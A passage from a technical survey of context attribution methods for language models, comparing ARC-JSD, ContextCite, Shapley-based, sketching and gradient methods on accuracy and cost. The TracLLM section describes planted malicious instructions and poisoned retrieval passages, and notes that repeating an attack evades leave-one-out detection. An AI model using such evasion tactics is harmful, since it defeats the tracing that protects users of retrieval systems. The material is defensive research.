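| MuSiQue | 1,000 | 93.6 | 54.5 / 60.6 | 60.3 / 76.8 | 51.8 / 65.3 | 60.9 / 78.2 |

ARC-JSD is more accurate than ContextCite in all twelve comparisons. Li and colleagues report an average gain of about 10.7%, but the figures in the table average 10.6 percentage points, or about 16% of ContextCite's average accuracy. The gain averages 5.7 points on TyDi QA, 12.8 on HotpotQA and 13.4 on MuSiQue. ARC-JSD's accuracy itself is also more impressive on the long contexts, because a random guess would almost always be wrong on MuSiQue but is right about one time in five on TyDi QA, where there are fewer than five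 sentences to choose from.

The conference version plots accuracy against computation for ARC-JSD and four baselines. Li and colleagues describe ContextCite, AttriBoT and SelfCite as typical baselines that score by log-probability or KL divergence, and they object to the amount of computation that gradient-based methods such as MIRAGE require. SelfCite also fine-tunes the model to cite. Li and colleagues later added MuSiQue runs on Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B, where ARC-JSD again had the best trade-off between accuracy and computation.

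It is unclear how much of ARC-JSD's gain over ContextCite is due to JSD, because the methods differ in two ways. ARC-JSD removes one sentence at a time instead of random sets, and it measures the change by JSD instead of by the answer's probability. The first difference could produce most of the gain, because top-1 accuracy depends on finding a single sentence, which is exactly what removing sentences one at a time tests for. The control that would separate the two differences is again the plain log-probability drop, computed by exact leave-one-out. It takes as much compute as ARC-JSD, and AttriBoT only approximates it.

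### Supporting sentences and sentences the model used

The labels are a bigger problem than the missing control. The dataset makers marked the text that supports the correct answer before any of the four models had seen the question, so the labels are the same for every model. The evaluation therefore uses corroborative labels to test a contributive method, which is meant to find the text that led a particular model to its answer.

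The two standards often agree. When a model needs the context to answer and uses it correctly, the supporting sentence is also the one it used. But a supporting sentence that the model didn't need, like the one about Canberra, should score near zero, and this evaluation would count that score as an error. A method could also reach 100% on this evaluation by matching sentences to answers without running the model.

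The results suggest that accuracy depends partly on the model, because the accuracy of ContextCite and ARC-JSD rises or falls together in all six comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family on the same dataset. Both methods do better on the larger model in five comparisons, but both do worse for Qwen2 on TyDi QA, where ARC-JSD falls from 84.1% to 80.0%. Perhaps the larger Qwen2 model could answer more of the questions without the context, but this is only a guess, since Gemma2 shows no such drop.

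In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models make claims from memory that the retrieved passages also support. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model reported the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide came from memory. Among five Qwen2.5 models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. The rate was also higher when the false date was less plausible. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century.

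Abbas and colleagues then checked whether existing methods could distinguish the two kinds of claim. They report AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim of one kind above a randomly chosen claim of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. Models that test whether a passage entails a claim did no better than chance. Leave-one-out did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667 depending on the model. Abbas and colleagues removed whole passages and measured the drop in likelihood, so these figures don't carry over directly to ARC-JSD. They are still a poor result for leave-one-out methods, which include ARC-JSD, on the question that the labels can't test.

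Li and colleagues also had a GPT-4.1 model judge the answers for which ARC-JSD had picked a labelled sentence. It judged between 98.9% and 99.8% of them correct. If that covers the whole sample, Qwen2-1.5B must have answered at least 60% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, which would be surprisingly good for such a small model. In any case, almost all of ARC-JSD's successes are on questions the model answered correctly, but engineers usually want attribution for wrong answers.

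Li and colleagues don't present them this way, but two examples in their appendix show what the method can do there. One context lists high potassium levels and rapid swelling as side effects of ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, and separately says that pregnant patients must not take them because they harm the fetus. Asked why pregnant patients must not take them, the model wrongly presents the side effects as effects of taking the drugs during pregnancy. The sentence about pregnancy scores highest, at 20.31, and the sentence the model misused comes second, at 16.71.

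The other example concerns the rights that American police must read to a suspect. According to the context, a suspect who waives these rights must do so "voluntarily, knowingly, and intelligently". The model instead writes that the police must inform suspects in that manner. The sentence on waivers has the second-highest score, 6.10, after the list of rights at 8.65. In both examples, the second-highest-scoring sentence points directly to the error. An evaluation that checks only whether the top sentence supports the correct answer does not credit the method for this.

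### What it costs

The usual estimate for one run of a model with $P$ parameters is $2P$ operations per token of input. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, apply it to leave-one-out. If a sentence has $T$ tokens, the full run of ARC-JSD reads $|C|$ sentences and each of the $|C|$ ablated runs reads $|C|-1$. That makes $|C|^2$ sentences in total, at a cost of

$$2PT\,|C|^2.$$

The question and the answer add a little to each run, which the estimate ignores.

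Li and colleagues estimate ContextCite's compute as $2PT\,n^2$ for $n$ runs. Leave-one-out's compute is quadratic because the number of runs grows with the number of sentences in each run. In ContextCite, the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of sentences. The $n^2$ would be correct only if each of the 256 runs processed 256 sentences, but an average MuSiQue context has 94.

Nor does a ContextCite run read the whole context. The published algorithm draws each set of sentences uniformly from all possible sets, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for every sentence. The average run keeps half of them, so $n$ runs cost

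$$2PT \cdot n \cdot \tfrac12|C| = PT\,n\,|C|.$$

Divided by ARC-JSD's cost, this is $n/(2|C|)$ instead of $n^2/|C|^2$. With 256 runs:

| Dataset | Runs for ARC-JSD | ContextCite's relative cost by $n^2$ | By the sentences it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 6 | 2,844 times | 27 times |
| HotpotQA | 52 | 25 times | 2.5 times |
| MuSiQue | 95 | 7.5 times | 1.4 times |

Li and colleagues also timed both methods and found ARC-JSD up to three times faster, which fits the last column for HotpotQA and MuSiQue. On TyDi QA, even the corrected estimate is far too high, perhaps because the fixed overhead of each run takes longer than processing a context of only about 100 words.

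The correction doesn't affect ARC-JSD's lead in accuracy, but it nearly removes its compute advantage on the longest contexts. That advantage also depends on giving ContextCite 256 runs, a number Li and colleagues chose because ContextCite's surrogate model then fits well. ContextCite uses less compute than ARC-JSD when its number of runs, $n$, is less than twice the number of sentences, or about 187 on MuSiQue. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate ContextCite with 32 runs on a context of 98 sentences. On MuSiQue, 32 runs would use about a sixth as much compute as ARC-JSD, but nobody has reported ContextCite's accuracy on this test with that many runs.

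Leave-one-out can also be done with less computation by reusing intermediate results. A transformer's intermediate results at one position depend only on that position and the ones before it. Deleting the fiftieth sentence doesn't change the results for the first 49, so the software can store and reuse them. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel show that this saves about half of the computation and leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding. It works for both JSD and the log-probability drop because it doesn't alter the model's output. ContextCite gains less from it because two random sets of sentences rarely begin with the same long stretch of text.

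AttriBoT's other shortcuts are approximations. One removes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. This relies on a paragraph's log-probability drop being close to the sum of its sentences' drops. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA. JSD has an upper limit at each token, so a paragraph's JSD score may not match the sum of its sentences' scores as closely. Another shortcut uses a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer. Together the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster for models of about 70 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have tried the approximate ones with JSD.

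### Removing a whole role

The removed unit doesn't have to be a sentence. In *IHDec*, Liu and colleagues remove everything that one role contributed to a conversation. The roles are the system prompt, where the operator of a chatbot sets its rules, the user's messages, and the model's own earlier replies. If they conflict, the system prompt should win. For a prompt $\mathcal{P}$ and a role $R$, the influence of the role is

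$$I(R) = \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(\cdot \mid \mathcal{P}),\; p(\cdot \mid \mathcal{P} \setminus R)\big).$$

Liu and colleagues base their diagnosis on the effect of a deletion on only the first token of the reply. They examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ISE, a version trained to respect the hierarchy of roles. In multi-turn conversations, the system prompt's average influence on ISE was no greater than the user's, even in replies that obeyed the system prompt. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the system prompt losing control. But deleting the user's request is bound to change the reply even when the model follows its rules, so a large score for the user doesn't mean that the model has broken one.

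The score works fairly well as a trigger for correction. IHDec measures each role's influence while the model writes. If a lower-ranking role outweighs a higher-ranking one, IHDec shifts the next-token scores towards what the model predicts without the lower-ranking role and away from what it predicts without the higher-ranking one. On conversations with conflicting instructions, this raised Llama's accuracy from 23.2% to 51.4%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.8%, below the 49.7% achieved by a rival method that retrains the model. Its accuracy on conversations without a conflict fell by about five points. The extra runs roughly double the response time.

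Liu and colleagues call JSD a "diagnostic proxy" for influence rather than a strict causal identifier. Removing a role also shortens the prompt, moves the remaining text and changes how the model spreads its attention, and any of these could shift the distribution. To test the effect of position, they moved the system prompt to the end of the context, where text might be expected to have the most influence, but the user's messages still outweighed it.

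The caveat also applies to ARC-JSD, though with less force. Deleting a sentence does cause the change in the output, but the cause could be the lost content or the change in the length of the prompt and the position of its text. The other sentences provide a rough control, because deleting any of them also shortens the prompt and moves the text after it. In the Ratata example, five such deletions scored between 0.02 and 0.24, while deleting the birth date scored 18.64. A change in length or position can't plausibly explain that gap. IHDec has no comparable control, because it has only two or three roles and their lengths are very different.

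## Evidence that is repeated or needed in combination

Leave-one-out misses a fact that the context states twice, because one statement remains when the other is deleted. This may be what happened with the link between Mauro Scocco and Ratata. When an answer depends on two sentences together, leave-one-out credits each with the whole effect, because deleting either one ruins the answer.

### Two sentences and an effect of size 1

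Suppose only sentences A and B matter. Let $f$ be 1 if the remaining context is enough to produce the answer and 0 if it isn't. In the library example, A and B might each state that the library reopened on Tuesday, so either is enough. Or A might state that the library reopened the day after the council met, while B states that the council met on Monday. Then the model needs both to answer "Tuesday".

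| Sentences in the context | $f$ if either is enough | $f$ if it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Leave-one-out scores A by $f(A,B) - f(B)$. This is $1-1=0$ if either sentence alone is enough and $1-0=1$ if both are needed. B gets the same score as A, here and below, because the table is symmetric.

A linear fit approximates $f$ by $b + w_A v_A + w_B v_B$, where $v_A$ is 1 if A is in the context and 0 if it isn't. If all four rows occur equally often, the presence of A carries no information about the presence of B. The least-squares weight $w_A$ is then the average of $f$ with A minus the average without it:

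$$\text{either: } \tfrac{1+1}{2} - \tfrac{0+1}{2} = \tfrac12, \qquad \text{both: } \tfrac{0+1}{2} - \tfrac{0+0}{2} = \tfrac12.$$

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For context sentences, it is each sentence's average contribution when the sentences are added to an empty context in every possible order. With two sentences, A and B, A contributes $f(A)-f(\varnothing)$ if it is added first and $f(A,B)-f(B)$ if it is added second. A's average is $(1+0)/2$ if either sentence is enough and $(0+1)/2$ if both are needed.

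| Score | Either is enough | It takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Linear fit over random subsets | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each sentence alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The linear fit and the Shapley values identify the evidence in both cases but don't show which case applies. With two sentences, the Shapley value is the average of the first and last rows of the table, and averaging hides the difference between them. Computing both rows shows which case applies, but requires one extra short run per sentence.

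Another way is to measure the interaction between the sentences, $f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing)$, which is $-1$ if either sentence is enough on its own and $+1$ if both are needed. But a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs to test. *SPEX* (2025) uses techniques from channel coding to find interactions among more than 1,000 parts of an input without testing every combination. On three datasets, including HotpotQA, it predicted the effects of removals better than earlier methods. It assumes that few interactions matter, and can fail when many do.

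The linear fit and the Shapley value agree only when at most two sentences repeat a fact or are needed together. If a context has $k$ copies of a fact, each copy is equally likely to come first in a random ordering, so its Shapley value is $1/k$. In the linear fit, a copy makes a difference only in subsets that lack the other $k-1$, so its weight is $1/2^{k-1}$. With five copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.2 but a linear weight of about 0.06. Both formulas also hold if the answer requires all $k$ sentences together.

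If we ignore that the fixed answer already names Scocco, the Ratata question mixes the two cases, because the model needs the date of birth and either of two sentences that link Scocco to the group. Leave-one-out gives 1 for the date and 0 for each link, much like the published scores. The Shapley values are 0.67 for the date and 0.17 for each link, and the linear fit gives 0.75 for the date and 0.25 for each link.

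ARC-JSD has the same problem. An answer that the context states twice could trigger the "low-evidence" flag that Li and colleagues suggest, even though it has more support than most answers. Under the rule that Trinh and colleagues added to AttriBoT, scores of zero for both statements would even mean that the model knew the fact from training.

### ContextCite's linear fit

ContextCite applies the linear fit to a real model. For a context of $d$ sentences, it works as follows:

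1. Toss a fair coin for each sentence to get a random mask $v$, a list of $d$ ones and zeros.
2. Delete the sentences marked 0 and score the original answer with the rest, which gives a probability $f(v)$.
3. Convert the probability to a logit, $g(v) = \ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$.
4. Repeat this for $n$ masks.
5. Fit $g(v) \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$ by LASSO, a form of least squares that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values.
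6. Use $w_i$ as the score of sentence $i$.

The logit is needed because a sum of weights can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. If the statement to attribute is the single word "Tuesday", a probability of 0.96 becomes 3.18 and one of 0.12 becomes $-1.99$. A sentence that raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.96 on its own would get a weight of about 5.2. Each run gives the probability of every token in the answer, so the same masks can also be used to attribute any other phrase in it.

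The LASSO penalty lets Cohen-Wang and colleagues score 98 sentences with only 32 masks. With ordinary least squares, infinitely many sets of 98 weights would fit 32 results perfectly. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which works if few sentences matter. Because the masks are independent coin tosses, a known theorem implies that the number of masks needed grows as $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter and $d$ is the total number of sentences. Going from 98 sentences to 980 raises $\log d$ by only about half.

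To check that $k$ is usually small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. This leave-one-out test misses repeated sentences, so the evidence for sparsity is weakest when the context repeats information.

### How well the fit predicts removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sentences together. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses fresh random masks. For each mask, it sums the scores of the remaining sentences. It then takes the rank correlation across masks between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities.

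In the two-sentence example, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give an LDS of 0.82 whether the answer needs both sentences or either one is enough. Leave-one-out also reaches 0.82 when both are needed. When either one is enough, leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, so it predicts the same result for every mask and the correlation is undefined.

The tests covered up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out measures the drop from deleting each sentence. ContextCite could therefore beat it only on the LDS or when the test deleted three or five sentences. ContextCite also needed fewer runs on long contexts, such as the whole Wikipedia articles used for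 TyDi QA, which averaged 166 sentences.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give figures for the log-probability drop on 1,000 news articles that a model had summarised:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 8 masks | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| ContextCite, 64 masks | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| TokenShapley | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.72 | 0.30 |

A drop of 1.38 makes the summary about four times less probable. ContextCite has an advantage on this measure because it fits its weights to the answer's probability when parts of the context are removed.

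A linear model can handle many questions that need several sentences of context. When asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, Llama-3-70B named Steven Wilson and the album *Grace for Drowning*. ContextCite gave a score of 7.96 to the sentence with the release date, 5.17 to the one on King Crimson and 4.88 to the one that introduces the album. Each sentence supplies different words of the answer, so their effects are roughly additive. Two sentences that jointly determine one word are harder to model, as with the council meeting and "Tuesday".

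Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information. If a context has five copies of a fact, a random mask deletes all five only once in 32 times. With 32 masks, there is a 36% chance that none of them deletes all five, leaving no change to fit. If the answer instead needs five sentences together, there is the same chance that no mask keeps all five and the answer always fails. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise setting aside a few masks and checking the LDS on them before trusting the scores. With five copies, this check needs far more than a few masks, because most masks would not change the answer.

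### Shapley values and TokenShapley

For a context $C$ of $n$ sentences, the Shapley value of sentence $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the sentences in $S$ come before $i$. Computing the sum exactly takes one run per subset. This is feasible in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which scores whole retrieved documents, because six documents have only 64 subsets. A MuSiQue context of 94 sentences has about $2 \times 10^{28}$ subsets, so the usual approach in such cases is to sample random orderings.

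Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear fit. For 98 sentences, it gives the subsets with one sentence about 25 times as much total weight as the subsets with 49. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's unweighted fit picked sentences with larger effects than Kernel SHAP did, especially when there were few masks. So the theoretical appeal of Shapley values doesn't guarantee better scores on a limited budget. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses such scores to shorten contexts, likewise found leave-one-out reasonable for small budgets and Shapley values more accurate and robust for larger ones.

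Shapley values handle duplicates well. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test that gives every AI agent in a team an identical clone. Each agent's leave-one-out credit falls to zero because its clone can always take over, while a reasonable method should split the credit equally between the two.

An equal split isn't always desirable. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides an answer into key points, rates how well each source supports each point, and counts only the best available source for a point. Suppose two sources support a point with ratings of 0.9 and 0.6. The weaker source contributes 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.3. The stronger gets $(0.9+0.3)/2 = 0.6$. The method is fast because it needs no model runs after the rating step. The ratings measure support, so the result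 is corroborative attribution, even though it uses Shapley values.

TokenShapley also avoids running the language model on subsets. It builds a simple predictor from the context, with one entry for each token that pairs the token with a vector representing the words before it. To attribute a token in the answer, it represents the question and the answer up to that token as a vector, then finds the context entries with the most similar vectors. These neighbours vote on the next token. The value of a set of entries is 1 if the vote produces the token the model wrote, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for this kind of predictor in time that grows at most with the square of the number of tokens.

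Xiao and colleagues used a single neighbour in all their experiments. With this setting, the method can represent repeated evidence but not combined evidence, a limitation they don't discuss. If the nearest entry in a set predicts the right token, it also does so alone, so no answer can require two entries together. An entry also gets positive credit only if its token is identical to the one in the answer. In the mosquito example, "a pair of wings" could get no positive credit for the word "two".

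TokenShapley found the right passage in 91–93% of cases on QuoteSum and 82–85% on Verifiability-Granular, datasets in which people had marked the passage behind each key word. Xiao and colleagues report gains of 11–23% over earlier methods, but they measured these against their own rerun of a method that compares hidden states. Against that method's published results, which exist for two of the three models, the gains are about 2 points on QuoteSum and 7 on Verifiability-Granular. On Natural Questions, TokenShapley and ContextCite with 256 masks had nearly equal F1 scores of 0.417 and 0.412.

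These labels again show which passage supports the answer. The Shapley values are exact, but they explain the nearest-neighbour predictor, and the language model may have used the context differently. ContextCite with 64 masks did better on the news summaries, where the measure was the effect of removing context on the language model itself.

### TracLLM's search through long contexts

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by scoring groups of passages before single ones. To find the $K$ most important passages, it repeatedly splits the context in half until there are more than $K$ groups. It then scores the groups, keeps the best $K$, splits each of those in half and scores again, until each group is a single passage.

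With 200 passages and $K=5$, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and takes six rounds of at most ten groups each. Estimating Shapley values from five random orderings per round takes at most 290 runs in total, compared with 1,000 for scoring all 200 passages directly. Later runs are also shorter because they leave out the discarded passages. But the search can't recover a passage it discards early.

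The choice of score matters in the first round. If copies of a fact are in different groups, leave-one-out scores each of those groups zero, and the search may drop them all. Shapley values give those groups credit, so the search can keep them. Wang and colleagues prove that the search with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage if any one of them is enough on its own or if all of them are needed, provided $K$ is at least the number of responsible passages. Their proof doesn't cover mixtures of these two cases, such as the Ratata question.

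TracLLM makes two further changes. First, it averages only the largest of a group's contributions, for example the top 20%, instead of averaging over all orderings. With five copies of a fact, each copy contributes 1 when it comes before the other four and 0 otherwise, so the full average is 0.2 and the average of the top fifth is about 1. This strengthens weak signals, but it also picks up chance fluctuations in irrelevant passages. Second, TracLLM combines several scoring methods by taking the highest score.

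The main tests concern attacks. In one, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in each of 100 long MuSiQue documents. In another, they planted five false passages for each question in the collection from which a RAG system retrieves, and gave the model 50 retrieved passages. The table shows what share of the passages each method picked were malicious, and how long it took per answer from Llama-3.1-8B:

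| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | False passages (Natural Questions) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley, sampled | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out does badly, as the two-sentence example predicts, because an attacker can evade it just by repeating the attack. Repetition may hurt ContextCite too. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own tests, ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time, but those tests used only one such instruction per document, and the models and documents were also different.

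TracLLM also looks slow in this comparison. Giving the model each passage alone does as well on the planted instructions and nearly as well on the false passages, in about a hundredth of the time. This works because each planted text is usually effective by itself. It would fail on an attack split across two texts, for example if one told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase and the other stated the phrase. Wang and colleagues use this example to explain why TracLLM needs Shapley values, but these two tests contain no such attack.

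### AttriBoT's shortcuts

One of AttriBoT's shortcuts for leave-one-out is to reuse stored results for the unchanged beginning of the context. This should halve the work, but Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured a speed-up of only about 1.6 times.

Removing whole paragraphs first saves more time. With ten paragraphs, the method might delete each in turn, keep the two whose deletion causes the largest drops, and then delete single sentences from a context containing only those two. On long contexts, the speed-up approaches the number of sentences per paragraph.

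Scoring the answer with a smaller model also works well. On HotpotQA, the drops from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was still 0.88, with roughly a seventieth of the 70-billion-parameter model's compute. A small model can also shortlist sentences for the large one to rescore. A shortlist of ten sentences from the 8-billion-parameter model contained 85% of the sentences with unusually large drops in the 70-billion-parameter model.

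With the full 300-fold speed-up, attribution takes about a thirtieth as long as generating the answer. On HotpotQA, the speed-up lowered average precision, which measures how high the human-labelled sentences rank, by 10%. The rankings agreed better with the human labels than with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel also rate ContextCite by how well it reproduces leave-one-out, and AttriBoT reaches the same agreement with far less computation. This test is fair for approximations to leave-one-out but biased as a test of attribution. If a context states a fact twice, ContextCite gives each copy a score of one half, while leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. ContextCite's scores are more informative, but they would earn no credit on this test.

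The shortcuts can also change what happens to repeated evidence. If two copies are in the same paragraph, deleting the paragraph has an effect of 1, while the effects of its sentences add up to 0. This mismatch is an easily computed sign of repetition. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a close match between the two measurements on HotpotQA, which suggests that repetition is rare within its paragraphs but doesn't rule out repetition across them. If the copies are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0 and the method may discard both. If it keeps only one, that copy then scores 1 because the shortened context no longer contains the other.

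### Estimating every removal from a few sketches

AttriBoT doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) estimates all leave-one-out values with a provable error bound. The number of model evaluations it needs doesn't depend on the length of the context.

They first make removal gradual. Each part $i$ of the context gets a number $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and every attention head multiplies the part's unnormalised attention weights by $1-w_i$. The part is fully present when $w_i=0$, and the model runs as if the part were absent when $w_i=1$. The other tokens keep their positions, which avoids one side effect of deleting text. Let $\phi(w)$ be the answer's log-probability at $w$. The leave-one-out value of part $i$ is $\phi(e_i)$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere.

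A Taylor expansion around the full context then expresses $\phi(e_i)$ as the sum of the full run's value, a gradient term, and higher-degree terms. One backward pass through the model computes the gradient terms for all parts. The higher-degree terms are harder to compute, because a complete table of degree-$r$ coefficients has $n^r$ entries for $n$ parts.

Degree 2 shows how the method avoids the table. Suppose this part of the expansion is $w^{\top}Aw$, so that the value we want for part $i$ is the diagonal entry $A_{ii}$. Draw a vector $g$ of independent random complex numbers with mean 0 and average squared size 1. The model's derivatives in the direction $g$ give the product $Ag$ without computing $A$, and

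$$(Ag)_i\,\overline{g_i} = A_{ii}|g_i|^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} A_{ij}\, g_j\, \overline{g_i}.$$

The right-hand side averages to $A_{ii}$ because the terms with $j \ne i$ average to zero. A single random evaluation, called a sketch, gives an estimate for every part of the context. The algorithm discards extreme values and averages the rest across several sketches. For the parts whose estimates look noisiest, it computes the leave-one-out values exactly.

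The entries $A_{ij}$ that the sketch treats as noise are the interactions between parts. If either of two sentences is enough to support the answer, a simple form of $\phi$ is $1 - w_A w_B$. Only the product term shows the redundancy, and the sketch averages it out. Even a perfect leave-one-out estimate gives both sentences a score of 0.

The guarantee requires the function to be stable, which means that its Taylor coefficients shrink fast enough as the degree rises. The number of evaluations needed for an error of order $\varepsilon$ then grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this rate. But each evaluation involves higher derivatives and complex numbers, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the constants in the proof are large. For $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and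 a 1% chance of failure, they give a figure of nearly 20,000 evaluations. If the context had fewer parts than that, the algorithm would compute every value exactly.

Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages and asked what colour a heat-sensitive coating turns. Only the seventh passage contained the answer. They used the gradient to identify that passage, computed its value exactly, and estimated the values of the other eleven with eight sketches per trial. Over 128 trials, the estimates varied less than those from an earlier sketching method, and the coefficients shrank over the four degrees measured, as stability requires. Both results concern only the eleven passages without the answer. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that deleting each passage in turn may be faster when there are only twelve.

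## Comparing full context with no context, and the role of memory

The simplest removal deletes the whole context at once. It takes two runs of the model, however long the context is. One run has the documents and the question, the other has the question alone, and both score the same fixed answer. At answer token $i$ the contrast is

$$D_i = D\Big(p(\cdot \mid C, Q, r_{<i}),\; p(\cdot \mid Q, r_{<i})\Big),$$

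where $D$ can be the JSD, the KL divergence or any other measure of change. In the library example, $D_i$ would be large at "Tuesday" and close to zero at "Canberra".

Comparing full context with no context shows which words of the answer depended on the context, but not which sentence they depended on. It detects the effect of repeated evidence because removing the whole context removes every copy. The model can still use information stored in its weights, which this comparison doesn't remove.

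### From answer tokens back to context tokens

Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, built a two-step method called PECoRe on this contrast. The context here is the text before the sentence to translate. French has a masculine and a feminine "they", "ils" and "elles", and often only the earlier text settles which one is right. PECoRe works as follows:

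1. Translate the sentence with its context and keep the translation fixed.
2. Score the same translation without the context and compare the two distributions at each token.
3. Flag the tokens whose scores are at least one standard deviation above the average for that translation.
4. For each flagged token, such as "elles", find the token the model would write there without the context, such as "ils".
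5. Use gradients to find the context tokens that favour the first over the second.

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes very slightly. Here the inputs are the vectors that represent the context tokens, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all of them without further deletions.

Sarti and colleagues tried several measures in step 2 and checked the flagged words against human annotations. KL divergence did as well as or better than measures that use only the probability of the token in the translation. This is some evidence for comparing whole distributions, an approach Li and colleagues never tested against the plain log-probability drop. But the evidence comes from translation, and it is for KL divergence rather than JSD.

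The translation models also got many words right without any context. On one set of film and television subtitles, the best model chose the right pronoun in 83% of cases with the context, but it needed the context in only 58% of cases. In the other 25%, it would have been right without the context because of defaults such as using the masculine.

Tracing can also explain mistakes. One model translated the match score "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe linked the colon to a kick-off time of "10:00" in the preceding text. A kick-off time doesn't support a score, so only contributive attribution could find this source.

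Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted PECoRe to RAG under the name MIRAGE. It flags answer tokens by KL divergence. Let $r_i$ be a flagged token and $r_i'$ the token the model would write without the context. Then context token $c_j$ gets the score

$$a_{ij} = \Big\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\big[\,p(r_i \mid C,Q,r_{<i}) - p(r_i' \mid C,Q,r_{<i})\,\big]\Big\rVert.$$

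MIRAGE keeps the highest-scoring context tokens, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

Li and colleagues class MIRAGE as a corroborative method. The label fits how MIRAGE was evaluated but not how it works, since it looks for influence on the model. On 1,144 short answers in five languages, its citations agreed with human annotators 83.4% of the time on average, without tuning on annotated examples. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2% with machine translation. On long answers from Zephyr 7B, the F1 score for citations was 30.6 for the model's own citations and 45.6 with MIRAGE. The gain for Llama 2 7B was much smaller, from 26.0 to 27.6. The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, and an entailment model graded the long answers, so neither test measures whether a cited document influenced the model.

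In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a retrieved document explains that entering a code on the keypad will stop a burglar alarm, but the model wrote that entering the code prevents false alarms. MIRAGE cited nothing for this sentence, which Qi and colleagues count as correct because the document doesn't support it. But the model may well have mentioned the keypad because it misread that document, in which case a contributive method should have cited it.

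MIRAGE's threshold could cause such omissions because it depends on the scores of all the tokens in the answer. Suppose an answer has four tokens with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so no token reaches the threshold of 1.18, although three of the four depend on the context. Conversely, dividing every score by a thousand doesn't change which tokens are flagged, so an answer that barely depends on the context can still have flagged tokens.

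The gradient formula also fails to identify a source when the model would write the same token without the context. In that case $r_i'$ equals $r_i$, so their difference is zero and so is every score. For a word like "Canberra", MIRAGE as defined would find no source.

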